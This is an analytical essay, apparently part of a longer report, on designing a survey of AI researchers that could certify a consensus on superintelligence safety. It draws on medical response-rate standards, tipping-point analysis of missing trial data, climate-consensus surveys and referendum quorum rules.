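Medical journals have often set a minimum response rate for surveys. The *Canadian Medical Association Journal* (CMAJ) would not normally consider a survey if fewer than 60 percent of eligible participants responded (Huston, 1996, *Reporting on surveys*). In 2018, the editor of the *British Columbia Medical Journal* wrote that the journal didn't "really look at" surveys unless the rate was well over 50 percent (Richardson, 2018, *Spot-on studies*).

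CMAJ allowed exceptions for authors who could clearly demonstrate that their respondents represented the population, and for results that ran against the likely bias. Huston's example of the second was a survey of what doctors knew about treating hirsutism, or excess hair growth. Doctors who felt confident about the subject would be more willing to answer, so if even they knew little, the finding was probably sound, and the real gap in knowledge might be larger.

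The second exception could help a certifying survey only if the direction of the bias were known. Worried researchers seem slightly overrepresented in existing surveys, which would make near-agreement that AI is safe more convincing. But they might not be overrepresented in a survey whose result could end a ban.

CMAJ has since stopped stating a minimum response rate. A 2024 version of its *Submission guidelines* asks for a reporting checklist with survey papers and recommends an article on how to assess surveys. The change fits the argument of *Response Rates to Mail Surveys Published in Medical Journals* (1997), which called a response rate "at best an indirect indication" of bias and urged editors to worry less about thresholds and more about the bias itself. Groves and Peytcheva's pooled studies later supported this argument.

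There is still no agreed standard. Bennett, Khangura and colleagues (2011), in *Reporting Guidelines for Survey Research*, reviewed what journals told their authors and found little guidance and no consensus. Bianchini, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Surveys in clinical research*, write that a response rate of 70 percent is considered ideal, although web and email surveys commonly get less than 50 percent. They recommend a newer checklist called CROSS.

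Checklists make it easier to find out what a survey team did, but a team can complete every item and still report that 85 percent of the people it contacted never replied. A journal can accept that because its readers will judge the paper alongside others, but a government deciding on a ban needs a rule for what to conclude when so many answers are missing.

### Patients who drop out

Drug regulators have to make decisions despite missing data. Patients leave trials because of side effects, because the treatment isn't working, or because they feel better and don't bother to come back. Dropping out is therefore often related to the outcome, just as refusing a survey may be related to the person's opinion.

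Some drug trials count every missing patient as a failure. In trials of HIV drugs, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts a patient as a success only if a final blood test shows very little virus. A patient who misses the test stays in the total but can't count as a success. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan have adopted a guideline, *E9(R1)* (2019), that allows a company to build a similar rule into its definition of success, so that a patient who stops taking the drug counts as a failure.

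Suppose a company gives a drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100.

| | Improved | Did not improve | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Placebo | 40 | 50 | 10 |

Among the patients who stayed, 71 percent improved on the drug and 44 percent on the placebo, a difference of 26 points. Counting all the dropouts as failures lowers the figures to 60 and 40 percent and the difference to 20 points.

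This rule is not always as strict as it sounds. If a useless drug and a placebo are each given to 100 patients and both help half of those who take them, but 10 patients drop out of the drug group and 30 drop out of the placebo group, the drug appears to help 45 patients and the placebo only 35. In 2010 a US National Research Council panel, which the FDA had asked for advice, warned against relying on simple ways of filling in missing values without a scientific reason for them. Its report, *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials*, recommended that companies always show how much their results depend on their assumptions about the missing patients.

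*Tipping-point analysis* does this by having the company's statisticians make the assumptions steadily less favourable to the drug until the result no longer holds. They then ask whether anyone could believe the assumptions that overturned it.

In the example, they could assume that none of the 15 patients who dropped out of the drug group improved, then suppose that one of the 10 placebo dropouts improved, then two, and so on. With six, the comparison is 60 to 46, which is still statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, but with seven it is 60 to 47, which isn't. So even under the worst assumption about the drug group, the trial fails only if at least seven of the placebo dropouts improved.

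That is hard to believe, since only 44 percent of the placebo patients who stayed improved. It would be easier to believe if the placebo dropouts had left because they had recovered, so the regulator would want to know why they left. The result would hold even if all ten placebo dropouts had recovered, provided at least 4 of the 15 patients who left the drug group improved.

#### The same test for a survey

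A survey has no placebo group, but it can have a threshold. Let *T* be the share of researchers who must agree, *r* the response rate and *p* the share of respondents who agree. The result falls to the threshold when the share of nonrespondents who agree is

(*T* − *rp*) / (1 − *r*).

The 80 percent threshold used here is only an illustration. If 15 percent of researchers answer and 90 percent of them agree, the tipping point is (0.80 − 0.135)/0.85, or 78 percent. The survey would give the wrong answer if agreement were 12 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents. That would happen if people who agree were about two and a quarter times as likely to answer as people who don't. Even if every respondent agreed, the tipping point would fall only to 76 percent.

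The two-phase survey in the earlier example does much better. After its follow-up, it was missing opinions from only 16 percent of the sample, and an estimated 87 percent of the rest agreed. The tipping point is 41 percent, so to overturn the result, someone would have to believe that most of the researchers who were still silent disagreed, even though 85 percent of those who answered only under pressure had agreed.

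Pollsters usually weight the answers they get and then assume that people who didn't reply are similar to those who did. That makes sense for an election forecast, where an error in either direction is about equally bad and the pollster wants the best single guess. A drug regulator decides whether to allow something that could hurt people, and a company that wants permission has to show that the missing data don't matter. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Missing Data in Confirmatory Clinical Trials* (2010) warns against methods that are likely to favour the experimental treatment. The Statement on Superintelligence also puts the burden of proof on those who want permission, so the regulator's approach suits it better than the pollster's.

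Counting every missing answer as a failure would not work well in a survey, though. It gives the worst-case lower bound on the result. A trial can still succeed under this rule when 10 or 15 percent of its patients drop out, but a survey with a 15 percent response rate could not.

Patients rarely leave a trial to stop a drug from being approved, but if silence counts as a vote to keep a ban, researchers who support the ban might deliberately not respond. At a threshold of 80 percent, just over a fifth of the field could block certification this way. Tipping-point analysis is less vulnerable because it allows for evidence about why people didn't answer. An organised boycott could still affect the result, since it would make it reasonable to assume that those who stayed silent opposed certification.

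### How climate scientists measured a consensus

Climate science is the closest precedent for measuring agreement among scientists on a question with large political consequences. Four studies are especially relevant because they contacted thousands of researchers directly.

*Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009) reports the results of a very short questionnaire that Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman sent to Earth scientists, mostly at American universities and government laboratories. Myers and colleagues, including Doran, updated that survey in *Consensus revisited* (2021). Verheggen and colleagues surveyed people who had published on climate change, including its impacts and ways to limit it, for *Scientists' Views about Attribution of Global Warming* (2014).

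*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) is mainly a study of papers. Volunteers read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global climate change or global warming and recorded whether each endorsed the view that humans were causing it. The team also invited the authors by email to rate their own papers.

| Study | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Agreed that humans are responsible |
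|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | 10,257 | 3,146 | 31% | 82% of all respondents, 75 of 77 climate specialists |
| Cook and colleagues, 2013 (authors' own ratings) | 8,547 | about 1,200 | 14% | 97% of papers that took a position |
| Verheggen and colleagues, 2014 | about 6,550 | 1,868 | 29% | 90% of those with more than 10 climate papers |
| Myers and colleagues, 2021 | 10,929 | 2,780 | 25% | 91% of all respondents, 98.7% of 153 confirmed climate experts |

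The last column combines answers to different questions. Doran and Zimmerman asked whether human activity was a "significant contributing factor", while the 90 percent in Verheggen's survey agreed with the stronger claim that greenhouse gases from human activity were the dominant cause.

These response rates are only slightly higher than those of most AI surveys, and Cook's is slightly lower than the 2023 ESPAI's. None of these surveys could establish a consensus alone. In Doran and Zimmerman's survey, 31 percent responded and 82 percent of them agreed, so the worst-case bounds on agreement across the whole list are 25 and 94 percent.

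#### Seventy-seven specialists

Critics focused on the small number of specialists behind Doran and Zimmerman's 97 percent figure. Some pointed out that the team had written to more than 10,000 scientists and based that figure on the answers of 77.

This is unfair as a complaint about the denominator. Most of the people invited worked on other things, such as minerals or earthquakes, and the 77 were the respondents who named climate science as their field and had published more than half of their recent papers on climate change. A survey of doctors about heart surgery would also report the surgeons separately. But 77 is a small sample, and sampling error alone would allow a true level of dissent anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 9 percent. Nobody knows how many such specialists were invited, but if they answered at the same rate as everyone else, about 170 of them didn't reply.

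A related objection is that choosing experts by their publications selects for agreement, because journals may reject papers by sceptics. To avoid missing critics, Verheggen and colleagues included people who had signed public statements disputing mainstream climate science, some of whom had not published on the subject in academic journals. This group made up less than 5 percent of respondents and would, if anything, have lowered the reported agreement.

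The economist Richard Tol argued in 2016 that Cook's 97 percent did not match other surveys, several of which had found less agreement. Cook and colleagues replied in *Consensus on consensus* (2016) that Tol's comparison included groups with little expertise in climate, such as economic geologists. Across the studies they reviewed, agreement rose with expertise and was between 90 and 100 percent among publishing climate scientists.

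That is a good reply for climate science, where expertise is fairly easy to define and several definitions give much the same result. It would be harder to make for superintelligence, where several groups could claim to be the experts and nobody has shown that people who know more about the subject agree more about safety.

#### When an abstract takes no position

Tol also counted papers that took no position as failing to endorse the consensus, which is like counting a missing patient as a failure. About two thirds of Cook's abstracts took no position, so this method lowers the consensus figure from 97 percent to 33 percent. Cook and colleagues replied that it would also find no consensus on plate tectonics, because geologists don't restate in every abstract that continents move.

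The authors' own ratings provide a partial check, because they reveal what some of the silent abstracts left out. Authors rated 2,142 papers.

| | Volunteers, from the abstract | Authors, from the whole paper |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed human causation | 791 | 1,342 |
| Took no position | 1,339 | 761 |
| Rejected it | 12 | 39 |

Some papers that had seemed to take no position turned out to dissent, and the number of rejections more than tripled. But far more turned out to agree, so the consensus among papers with a position fell only from 98.5 to 97.2 percent. Asking the authors resembles a nonresponse follow-up, but its weakness is that 86 percent of them didn't reply.

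### What else supported the climate surveys

The low response rates mattered less in climate science because the surveys were never the main evidence. If the majority who didn't respond had rejected the consensus, their views should have shown up elsewhere.

Scientists who dispute the consensus on climate change would have shown up first in the literature, because scientists who ignore questionnaires still write papers. Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts on climate change in 2004 and found none that disputed the consensus. Lynas and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 papers published since 2012 for *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change in the peer-reviewed scientific literature* (2021) and found four that were sceptical. A review of papers can also have gaps, but they don't depend on whether authors reply to a survey.

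In 2005 the national academies of 11 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, also jointly stated that most of the recent warming was probably due to human activity. An academy's leaders can misjudge their members' views, but if a large majority had disagreed, they would probably have protested.

Finally, anyone who distrusted every survey could check the physical evidence and reach the same conclusion. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. The chemical signature of the added carbon dioxide also matches fossil fuels.

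#### Which of these exist for superintelligence?

A government should ask researchers to review the literature on AI safety, but the papers can only report how well methods work on existing systems. No number of those results would amount to a test on a superintelligent one. It is also harder to infer the views of researchers who don't answer a survey from their papers than it was in climate science. A climate scientist who doubted human causation would have had trouble writing about the causes of warming without revealing it, whereas an AI researcher can publish for years on training methods without mentioning whether superintelligence would be safe. Companies also keep some of the most relevant results secret.

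Academies could issue statements, and governments have already commissioned something similar. The first *International AI Safety Report*, which about 100 experts prepared in 2025, found that opinions varied greatly on how likely humans were to lose control of AI. Agreement in a later report would be useful support, particularly if its writers had seen evidence from inside the companies, but they would be judging the same untested systems as everyone else.

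The physical evidence is the hardest to replace. Climate scientists were explaining warming that had already happened, whereas a certifying survey would ask about a machine nobody had built. Tests on weaker systems could provide some evidence, as could the several years of solved alignment problems that Scher and colleagues propose as a condition. Someone would still have to argue that the results apply to a much more capable system. Drug companies face a similar problem when they move from animals to people. Regulators make them start with a few volunteers and stop if something goes wrong, but the first full test of a superintelligence might be the event the ban was meant to prevent.

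## What sampling and follow-up standards would a certifying survey need?

Climate scientists could tolerate weak surveys because they had so much other evidence. A government deciding whether to lift a ban on superintelligence would have far less, so its survey would need to be much stronger. No agency or treaty has set standards for such a survey. The specification below is a proposal based on experience with earlier surveys, and others could reasonably choose different numbers.

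| Part of the survey | Proposed standard |
|---|---|
| Target population | A written definition, published at least a year ahead |
| Sampling frame | One list merged from conference papers, preprint sites, safety organisations and AI companies' staff lists |
| Sample | About 1,500 people, drawn at random within several groups |
| First phase | Advance notice, invitation and reminders to all 1,500 |
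| Second phase | A random 300 of those who stay silent, paid in advance and approached in person |
| Reporting | Counts of every outcome, for each group and phase |
| Organiser | A body independent of AI companies, campaign groups and the officials who decide on the ban |

The definition has to be set early because changing it could change the result. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends that governments not change the basic rules of a referendum in the year before the vote. The same interval would suit a certifying survey. Eligibility should also depend on a person's status on a date before the announcement, so that a company can't change its share of the list by hiring or changing job titles.

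Several groups could count as the experts, and a merged frame lets the team report each of them separately. Only the companies know which of their staff build advanced systems without publishing, so a law would have to require them to hand over the names, which auditors could check against the payroll. The team would draw a set number of people from each group. If company staff are a small part of the field, the team would sample a larger share of them than of other groups and give each of their answers less weight in the total.

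A sample of 1,500 lets the team concentrate its effort. With 3,000 hours of staff time, it could spend nine minutes on each of 20,000 people or ten hours on each of 300 who don't respond at first. Researchers outside the sample might complain that nobody asked them. The Venice Commission rejects sampling for checking petition signatures, since a sample might happen to contain unusually many invalid ones. A random sample of researchers could also be unrepresentative by chance, but the team can calculate and allow for that risk, unlike the risk that nonrespondents hold different views from respondents.

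Full counts matter because a threshold creates a motive to cheat. The Venice Commission warns of a temptation to falsify turnout, and a survey team could raise its response rate without falsifying anything, by ruling that some people who didn't answer were ineligible. Suppose 80 percent of a sample of 1,500 people answer, after weighting, and 95 percent of them agree, so that 76 percent of the sample has agreed. If the team then decides that 75 of the people who didn't answer were never AI researchers, the response rate rises to 84 percent and the share agreeing rises to 80 percent. The team should therefore settle who is eligible before anyone answers, and publish enough for outsiders to redo the calculation.

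The Venice Commission's advice on referendums applies fairly well to the choice of who runs the survey. The Commission calls for an impartial body to deal with the question, the official information and the campaign money, and it accepts a membership balanced between supporters and opponents. Where referendums are rare, the body need not be permanent, but the law should define its composition in advance. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council that starts with the United States and China governs the whole agreement. That council would presumably decide when to lift the restrictions, so it shouldn't also run the survey. Each government could name half the members of a separate body to run it.

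### How much silence can the result survive?

Let *T* be the share of the target population that must agree, *p* the share of respondents who agree, and *R* the response rate, weighted so that each pursued person also counts for the silent people they represent. The strictest rule treats every missing answer as a failure to agree. The survey then passes only if

*R* × *p* ≥ *T*.

With a threshold of 80 percent and 95 percent agreement, *R* must be at least 0.80/0.95, or about 84 percent.

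| Share who must agree | Response rate needed if 90% of respondents agree | If 95% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 53% |
| Two thirds | 74% | 70% |
| 80% | 89% | 84% |
| 90% | 100% | 95% |

Sampling error raises the required response rate further. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 answer in the first phase and the team pursues 300 of the rest. The margin of error on *R* × *p* is then nearly 4 points, mostly because each pursued person represents four people who didn't answer in the first phase. To be reasonably sure of clearing 80 percent, the team would need a response rate of about 88 percent, so 85 percent of the people it pursues would have to answer.

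A looser rule allows nonrespondents to be less favourable than respondents, up to a gap of *d* percentage points. The survey passes if

*p* − (1 − *R*)*d* ≥ *T*,

so the largest gap it can tolerate is (*p* − *T*)/(1 − *R*). The strict rule is the extreme case in which *d* equals *p* and no nonrespondent agrees. The next table uses 95 percent agreement and a threshold of 90 percent. The bottom three rows assume the two-phase design just described, and the top row assumes a single phase with 225 answers.

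| Response rate | Largest tolerable gap | After allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 points | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 17 points | 9 points |
| 84% | 31 points | 17 points |

At a 15 percent response rate, the result fails if 89 percent of nonrespondents agree instead of 95, a difference too small to rule out. A 70 percent response rate leaves some room for nonrespondents to differ. Following up with 600 people instead of 300 would raise the 9 points to nearly 11, because much of the loss comes from the small second phase.

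The organisers would have to fix *d* before seeing any answers, or officials could choose whichever value gave the result they wanted. The follow-up would then help show whether that value was reasonable. If 97 percent agree in the first phase and 94 percent agree in the pursued group, the gap between willing and reluctant respondents is 3 points, and a tolerance *d* of 9 points is three times that. This would be fairly persuasive, though people who refuse even a visit could still differ from both groups.

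Higher response rates give less protection than they appear to in the table. In all four rows, ignoring sampling error, the result fails if people who agree are 2.1 times as likely to answer as people who don't. At a response rate of 15 percent, that means 16 percent of those who agree answer and 7.5 percent of the rest do, a gap that could easily arise without anyone intending it. At 70 percent, the figures are 74 percent and 35 percent. Nearly two thirds of the dissenters would have to keep refusing despite phone calls, visits and offers of money, which is hard to imagine unless they have a reason to refuse.

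### When everyone knows what the survey is for

A ban would give them a reason. A certifying survey couldn't use a vague invitation like AI Impacts', because its purpose would be written into law and reported in the news for months beforehand. It would also be wrong to hide from researchers that their answers could end a ban.

AI Impacts' check on respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines would also be unavailable, because few researchers would still fit that description after a public fight over superintelligence.

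Respondents can boycott a survey when its results have consequences, as happened with Britain's National Student Survey, which asks final-year students how satisfied they are with their courses. In 2017 the government began using the scores in a scheme for rating teaching, and planned to let some universities raise their fees based on the ratings. The National Union of Students called a boycott, and about 25 students' unions joined. Times Higher Education's *National Student Survey 2017* (2017) reports that the national response rate fell only from 72 to 68 percent. But the organisers publish a university's results only if at least half of its eligible students respond, and 12 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and Manchester, fell short. The boycott continued at Cambridge, where the response rate in its third year was 21 percent, according to the student newspaper Varsity (2019).

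A certifying survey could have the same problem, with a good overall response rate but few or no responses from one company or country. That is why the specification calls for counts by group. But if every group had to reach a minimum response rate, the staff of a single laboratory could block the result for everyone.

### Winning by staying at home

The universities' 50 percent rule works like a turnout quorum, which makes a referendum valid only if enough people vote. The Venice Commission advises against such quorums and gives an example in which 48 percent of electors favour a proposal, 5 percent oppose it and 47 percent don't intend to vote. The opponents would lose badly if they voted, because turnout would reach 53 percent, but they can defeat the proposal by staying at home, which keeps turnout at 48 percent, below the quorum.

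Italians can vote to repeal a law, but the result counts only if more than half of the electorate votes. Turnout was too low on 35 of the 39 repeal questions held since 1997, and on 34 of those 35, most of the votes cast were for repeal. In 1999 a change to the electoral law won 91.5 percent of the vote but failed because turnout was 49.6 percent. Opponents have learned to use the rule by not voting. *Italy* (Shelton, 2025) describes how Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to a polling station in June 2025 to declare that she would not vote, and urged her supporters to do the same. Turnout was about 30 percent. Some of the low turnout is due to apathy, since many of the questions were technical. But more than half of the electorate voted in four of the five constitutional referendums held since 2001, which have no quorum.

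Since 1997, local property tax measures in Oregon have needed a turnout of at least 50 percent. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) cites a count in which 141 of 1,117 measures failed only because turnout was too low. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough more people had voted *no* to meet the turnout requirement.

*Referendum Design, Quorum Rules and Turnout* (Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães, 2008) finds that a turnout quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points in referendums in European Union countries from 1970 to 2007. Herrera and Mattozzi explain how a rule meant to secure high turnout can lower it, using a model in which two parties spend money to bring out their supporters. In their example, with no quorum, both parties spend equally and half of the electorate is expected to vote. With a quorum of 40 percent, the party defending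 the status quo spends nothing and hopes that turnout falls short, and expected turnout drops to 35 percent. They conclude that a government wanting a given turnout should set the quorum at less than half of it.

Unlike in their model, the survey team itself makes most of the effort to get people to answer. But employers and campaign groups could easily play the parties' role, and a minimum response rate would give those who want to keep the ban the same reason not to encourage responses. Setting the minimum at half the rate the team hopes for would weaken that motive, but a survey that passed with 40 percent answering would prove little.

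### Rules that don't reward silence

The strict rule, *R* × *p* ≥ *T*, avoids the worst of this. *R* × *p* is the share of the whole sample that says yes, so answering no has the same effect as not responding, and an opponent can't help the other side by answering. In referendums this is called an approval quorum. The Venice Commission accepts approval quorums for questions of fundamental constitutional importance, but warns that a high one can make change excessively difficult.

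Laboratory experiments partly support the distinction. In *What are the best quorum rules?*, Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019) put 216 Heidelberg students into groups of nine and assigned each student to support either change or the status quo. Voting cost a random number of points between 0 and 100, and each student stated the most they would pay to vote. When a narrow majority was expected to favour change, supporters of the status quo would pay up to 46 points on average with no quorum and 43 with an approval quorum, but only 25 with a turnout quorum. Only the turnout quorum made outright boycotts more common.

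An earlier version of the experiment, reported in Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2013), *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts*, found that approval quorums also encouraged boycotts, although less than turnout quorums, which raised the chance of one by more than 40 percentage points. The later experiment paid students a small bonus for voting, to imitate a sense of civic duty, and approval quorums no longer encouraged boycotts. Researchers probably feel less duty to answer a survey than citizens feel to vote, so an approval quorum might still leave many opponents with no reason to reply. Their silence wouldn't change whether the survey passed, but the public would learn less about how many researchers actively disagreed.

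The looser rule has a different weakness. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and a team invites 1,000 researchers. Of these, 820 agree and answer, 80 disagree and can answer or stay silent, and 100 never answer.

| Rule | The 80 answer | The 80 stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% must respond | Passes, with 90% responding and 91% agreeing | Fails, with 82% responding |
| Silence counts as not agreeing | Passes with 82% | Passes with 82% |
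| Nonrespondents may be 20 points less favourable | Passes with 89% | Passes with 96% |

If the survey requires a minimum response rate, 8 percent of the researchers can block certification by boycotting it, even if the rest agree. If the rule instead assumes that agreement is 20 points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the boycott backfires, because it removes the boycotters' *no* answers from the count. The resulting estimate of 96 percent agreement is too high, since the true share would be 92 percent even if all 100 of the unreachable people agreed. The organisers could respond to an open boycott by assuming a larger gap, which would give the boycotters back some of their power to block certification.

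Letting people refuse on the record is a simple partial remedy. A certifying survey could offer a link for refusing, as AI Impacts did in 2024, count everyone who objected through it as not agreeing, and apply the looser rule only to people who did not respond at all. In the example, the result would be 82 percent plus whatever the team assumed about the 100 unreachable people. The drawback is that someone who objects to surveys in general would count against lifting the ban, so the link would have to make that clear.

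Another option is for certification to fail if more than a fixed share of the sample, say 10 percent, answers *no*. Referendum scholars call this a rejection quorum, and it encourages opponents to vote. In the Heidelberg experiment, it raised the amount supporters of the status quo would pay to vote from 46 to 61 points. It also discouraged the other side from voting, and the status quo's chance of winning against a five-to-four majority rose from 34 to 52 percent. Some tilt towards the status quo is acceptable for a ban that is supposed to stay until scientists agree. But the rule is useless on its own when few people answer. If 15 percent of the sample responds and 30 percent of respondents say *no*, they make up only 4.5 percent of the sample, too few to block certification.

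The best combination seems to be the strict rule when the team can reach the necessary response rate, and the looser rule, with recorded refusals and a rejection quorum, when it can't. A minimum response rate should never be a condition for passing.

### Staff who may not feel free to answer

Confidentiality gives employees of AI companies a reason not to respond that most academics don't have. Their contracts commonly forbid them to disclose confidential information, and their opinion of whether superintelligence will be safe may rest on the company's unpublished test results. Ticking "disagree" doesn't reveal those results, but an engineer may worry that it would still breach the contract, and so ignore the survey.

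Confidentiality obligations could bias the result as well as lower the response rate. An employee who thinks the company's methods work can usually say so without annoying anyone, but one who has seen a worrying test result has more to fear from speaking. Staff of the leading laboratories were underrepresented among respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and nearly a quarter of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. Neither fact shows how much confidentiality contributes, since these people are also busy and well paid.

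A law could remove part of the problem by stating that no contract prevents anyone from answering the survey. It would also have to cover former employees, who may have left because of what they saw. The survey should ask company staff only multiple-choice questions, because a written explanation could reveal a secret and identify the person who wrote it.

Anonymity is hard to arrange because the survey team needs to know who hasn't answered so it can follow up. Two organisations could split the work. One would hold the names and record only whether each person had replied, and the other would hold the answers, marked with each person's group and phase but not their identity. Small groups also need protection when results are published. If a company has six eligible safety researchers in the sample and all six disagree, publishing that figure reveals how each of them answered. The National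 Student Survey publishes nothing for fewer than ten respondents, according to *National Student Survey 2017 results show high levels of student satisfaction* (2017), a notice from HEFCE, the English universities' funding council. A certifying survey could adopt the same minimum.

A certifying survey should keep even participation secret. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, point out that quorum rules can compromise the secrecy of the vote and so expose voters to social and political pressure. If everyone who opposes a proposal stays home, anyone seen voting must support it. If most doubters in a laboratory boycotted the survey, colleagues could similarly assume that anyone who answered was not a doubter.

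### How long would a result last?

Opinion in the field can change quickly. Grace and colleagues combined their respondents' forecasts to estimate when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, but it was 2047 in the 2023 survey. Views on safety might change as fast after an accident or a breakthrough, so a result should expire, perhaps after a year, and earlier if companies build a clearly new kind of system.

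A government that wanted to lift the ban could repeat the survey until it passed. Suppose true agreement is just below the threshold, and the rule requires the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie above it. Each survey then has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. Over ten annual surveys with fresh samples, the chance of at least one false pass is 22 percent. Requiring two passes in a row reduces that chance to below 1 percent, but delays certification by a year when the agreement is real. The two-pass rule protects only against sampling error, because a boycott or a frightened workforce would distort every round in the same direction.

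### What it would cost

AI Impacts paid about 2,000 people $50 each in 2023, about $100,000 in all. Katja Grace describes getting the money to them, "across lots of countries and banking situations", as miserable. A certifying survey would pay far fewer people, but far more each. The hours and wages below are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First-phase payments | $50 to each of 300 respondents | $15,000 |
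| Second-phase payments | $500 in advance to each of 300 people | $150,000 |
| Personal contact | 10 hours for each of the 300, at $75 an hour | $225,000 |
| Building and checking the frame | 2,000 hours at $75 an hour | $150,000 |
| **Total** | | **$540,000** |

The payments come to $165,000, about two thirds more than AI Impacts paid, for a fifth as many answers. Doubling the second phase to 600 people would bring the total to a little over $900,000, and audits, translation and legal work would add more. That is still a small sum for a decision of this kind. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 top AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. They estimate that 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is roughly what the whole survey would cost.

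### Can anyone reach these response rates?

One objection is that busy researchers won't respond at anything like these rates, whatever the budget. The trials with doctors support this objection. A follow-up as successful as the best of them would raise the weighted response rate to only 49 percent. If 95 percent of respondents agreed, agreement under the strict rule would then be 46 percent, which is less than a majority.

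If 49 percent of experts responded, 95 percent of respondents agreed and the threshold were 80 percent, a survey could pass under the looser rule with only about 66 percent agreement among nonrespondents. That is 29 points lower than among respondents, before allowing for sampling error. A government that accepted this rule would therefore need very strong agreement among respondents more than a record response rate.

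A certifying survey could also raise its response rate in ways that no survey of AI researchers has tried. The law could require companies to give their technical staff a paid hour to answer. Companies would have to give it to all of them, so that managers couldn't tell who was in the sample, and nobody should have to answer in front of a supervisor. If company staff made up 30 percent of the target population and 95 percent of them responded, the overall rate would rise from 49 to about 63 percent. Academics would still be less likely to respond. Their universities could give them the same hour, but that wouldn't oblige them to have an opinion, and resentful answers may be worth little.

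With a standing panel, the organisers would spend heavily once to recruit a random sample, then question the same people each year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that repeated questions to a fixed panel may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. But some people would still decline to join, and some members would miss rounds. If 60 percent of those invited join and 90 percent of members answer a given round, the response rate for that round is 54 percent. Members would also become known over time, and lobbyists would have years to influence them. Replacing a third of the panel each year would limit the lobbying but bring back some of the cost of recruitment.

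The same review describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their answers. The method would be a poor substitute for the survey because it encourages people to converge and tends to lose participants between rounds.

If none of this worked, the survey could still be used to block lifting the ban, though not to justify lifting it, because disproving a consensus takes far fewer answers than proving one. If half of the sample responded and 45 percent of them disagreed, at least 22.5 percent of the whole sample would disagree, so 80 percent agreement within the sample would be impossible whatever the nonrespondents thought.
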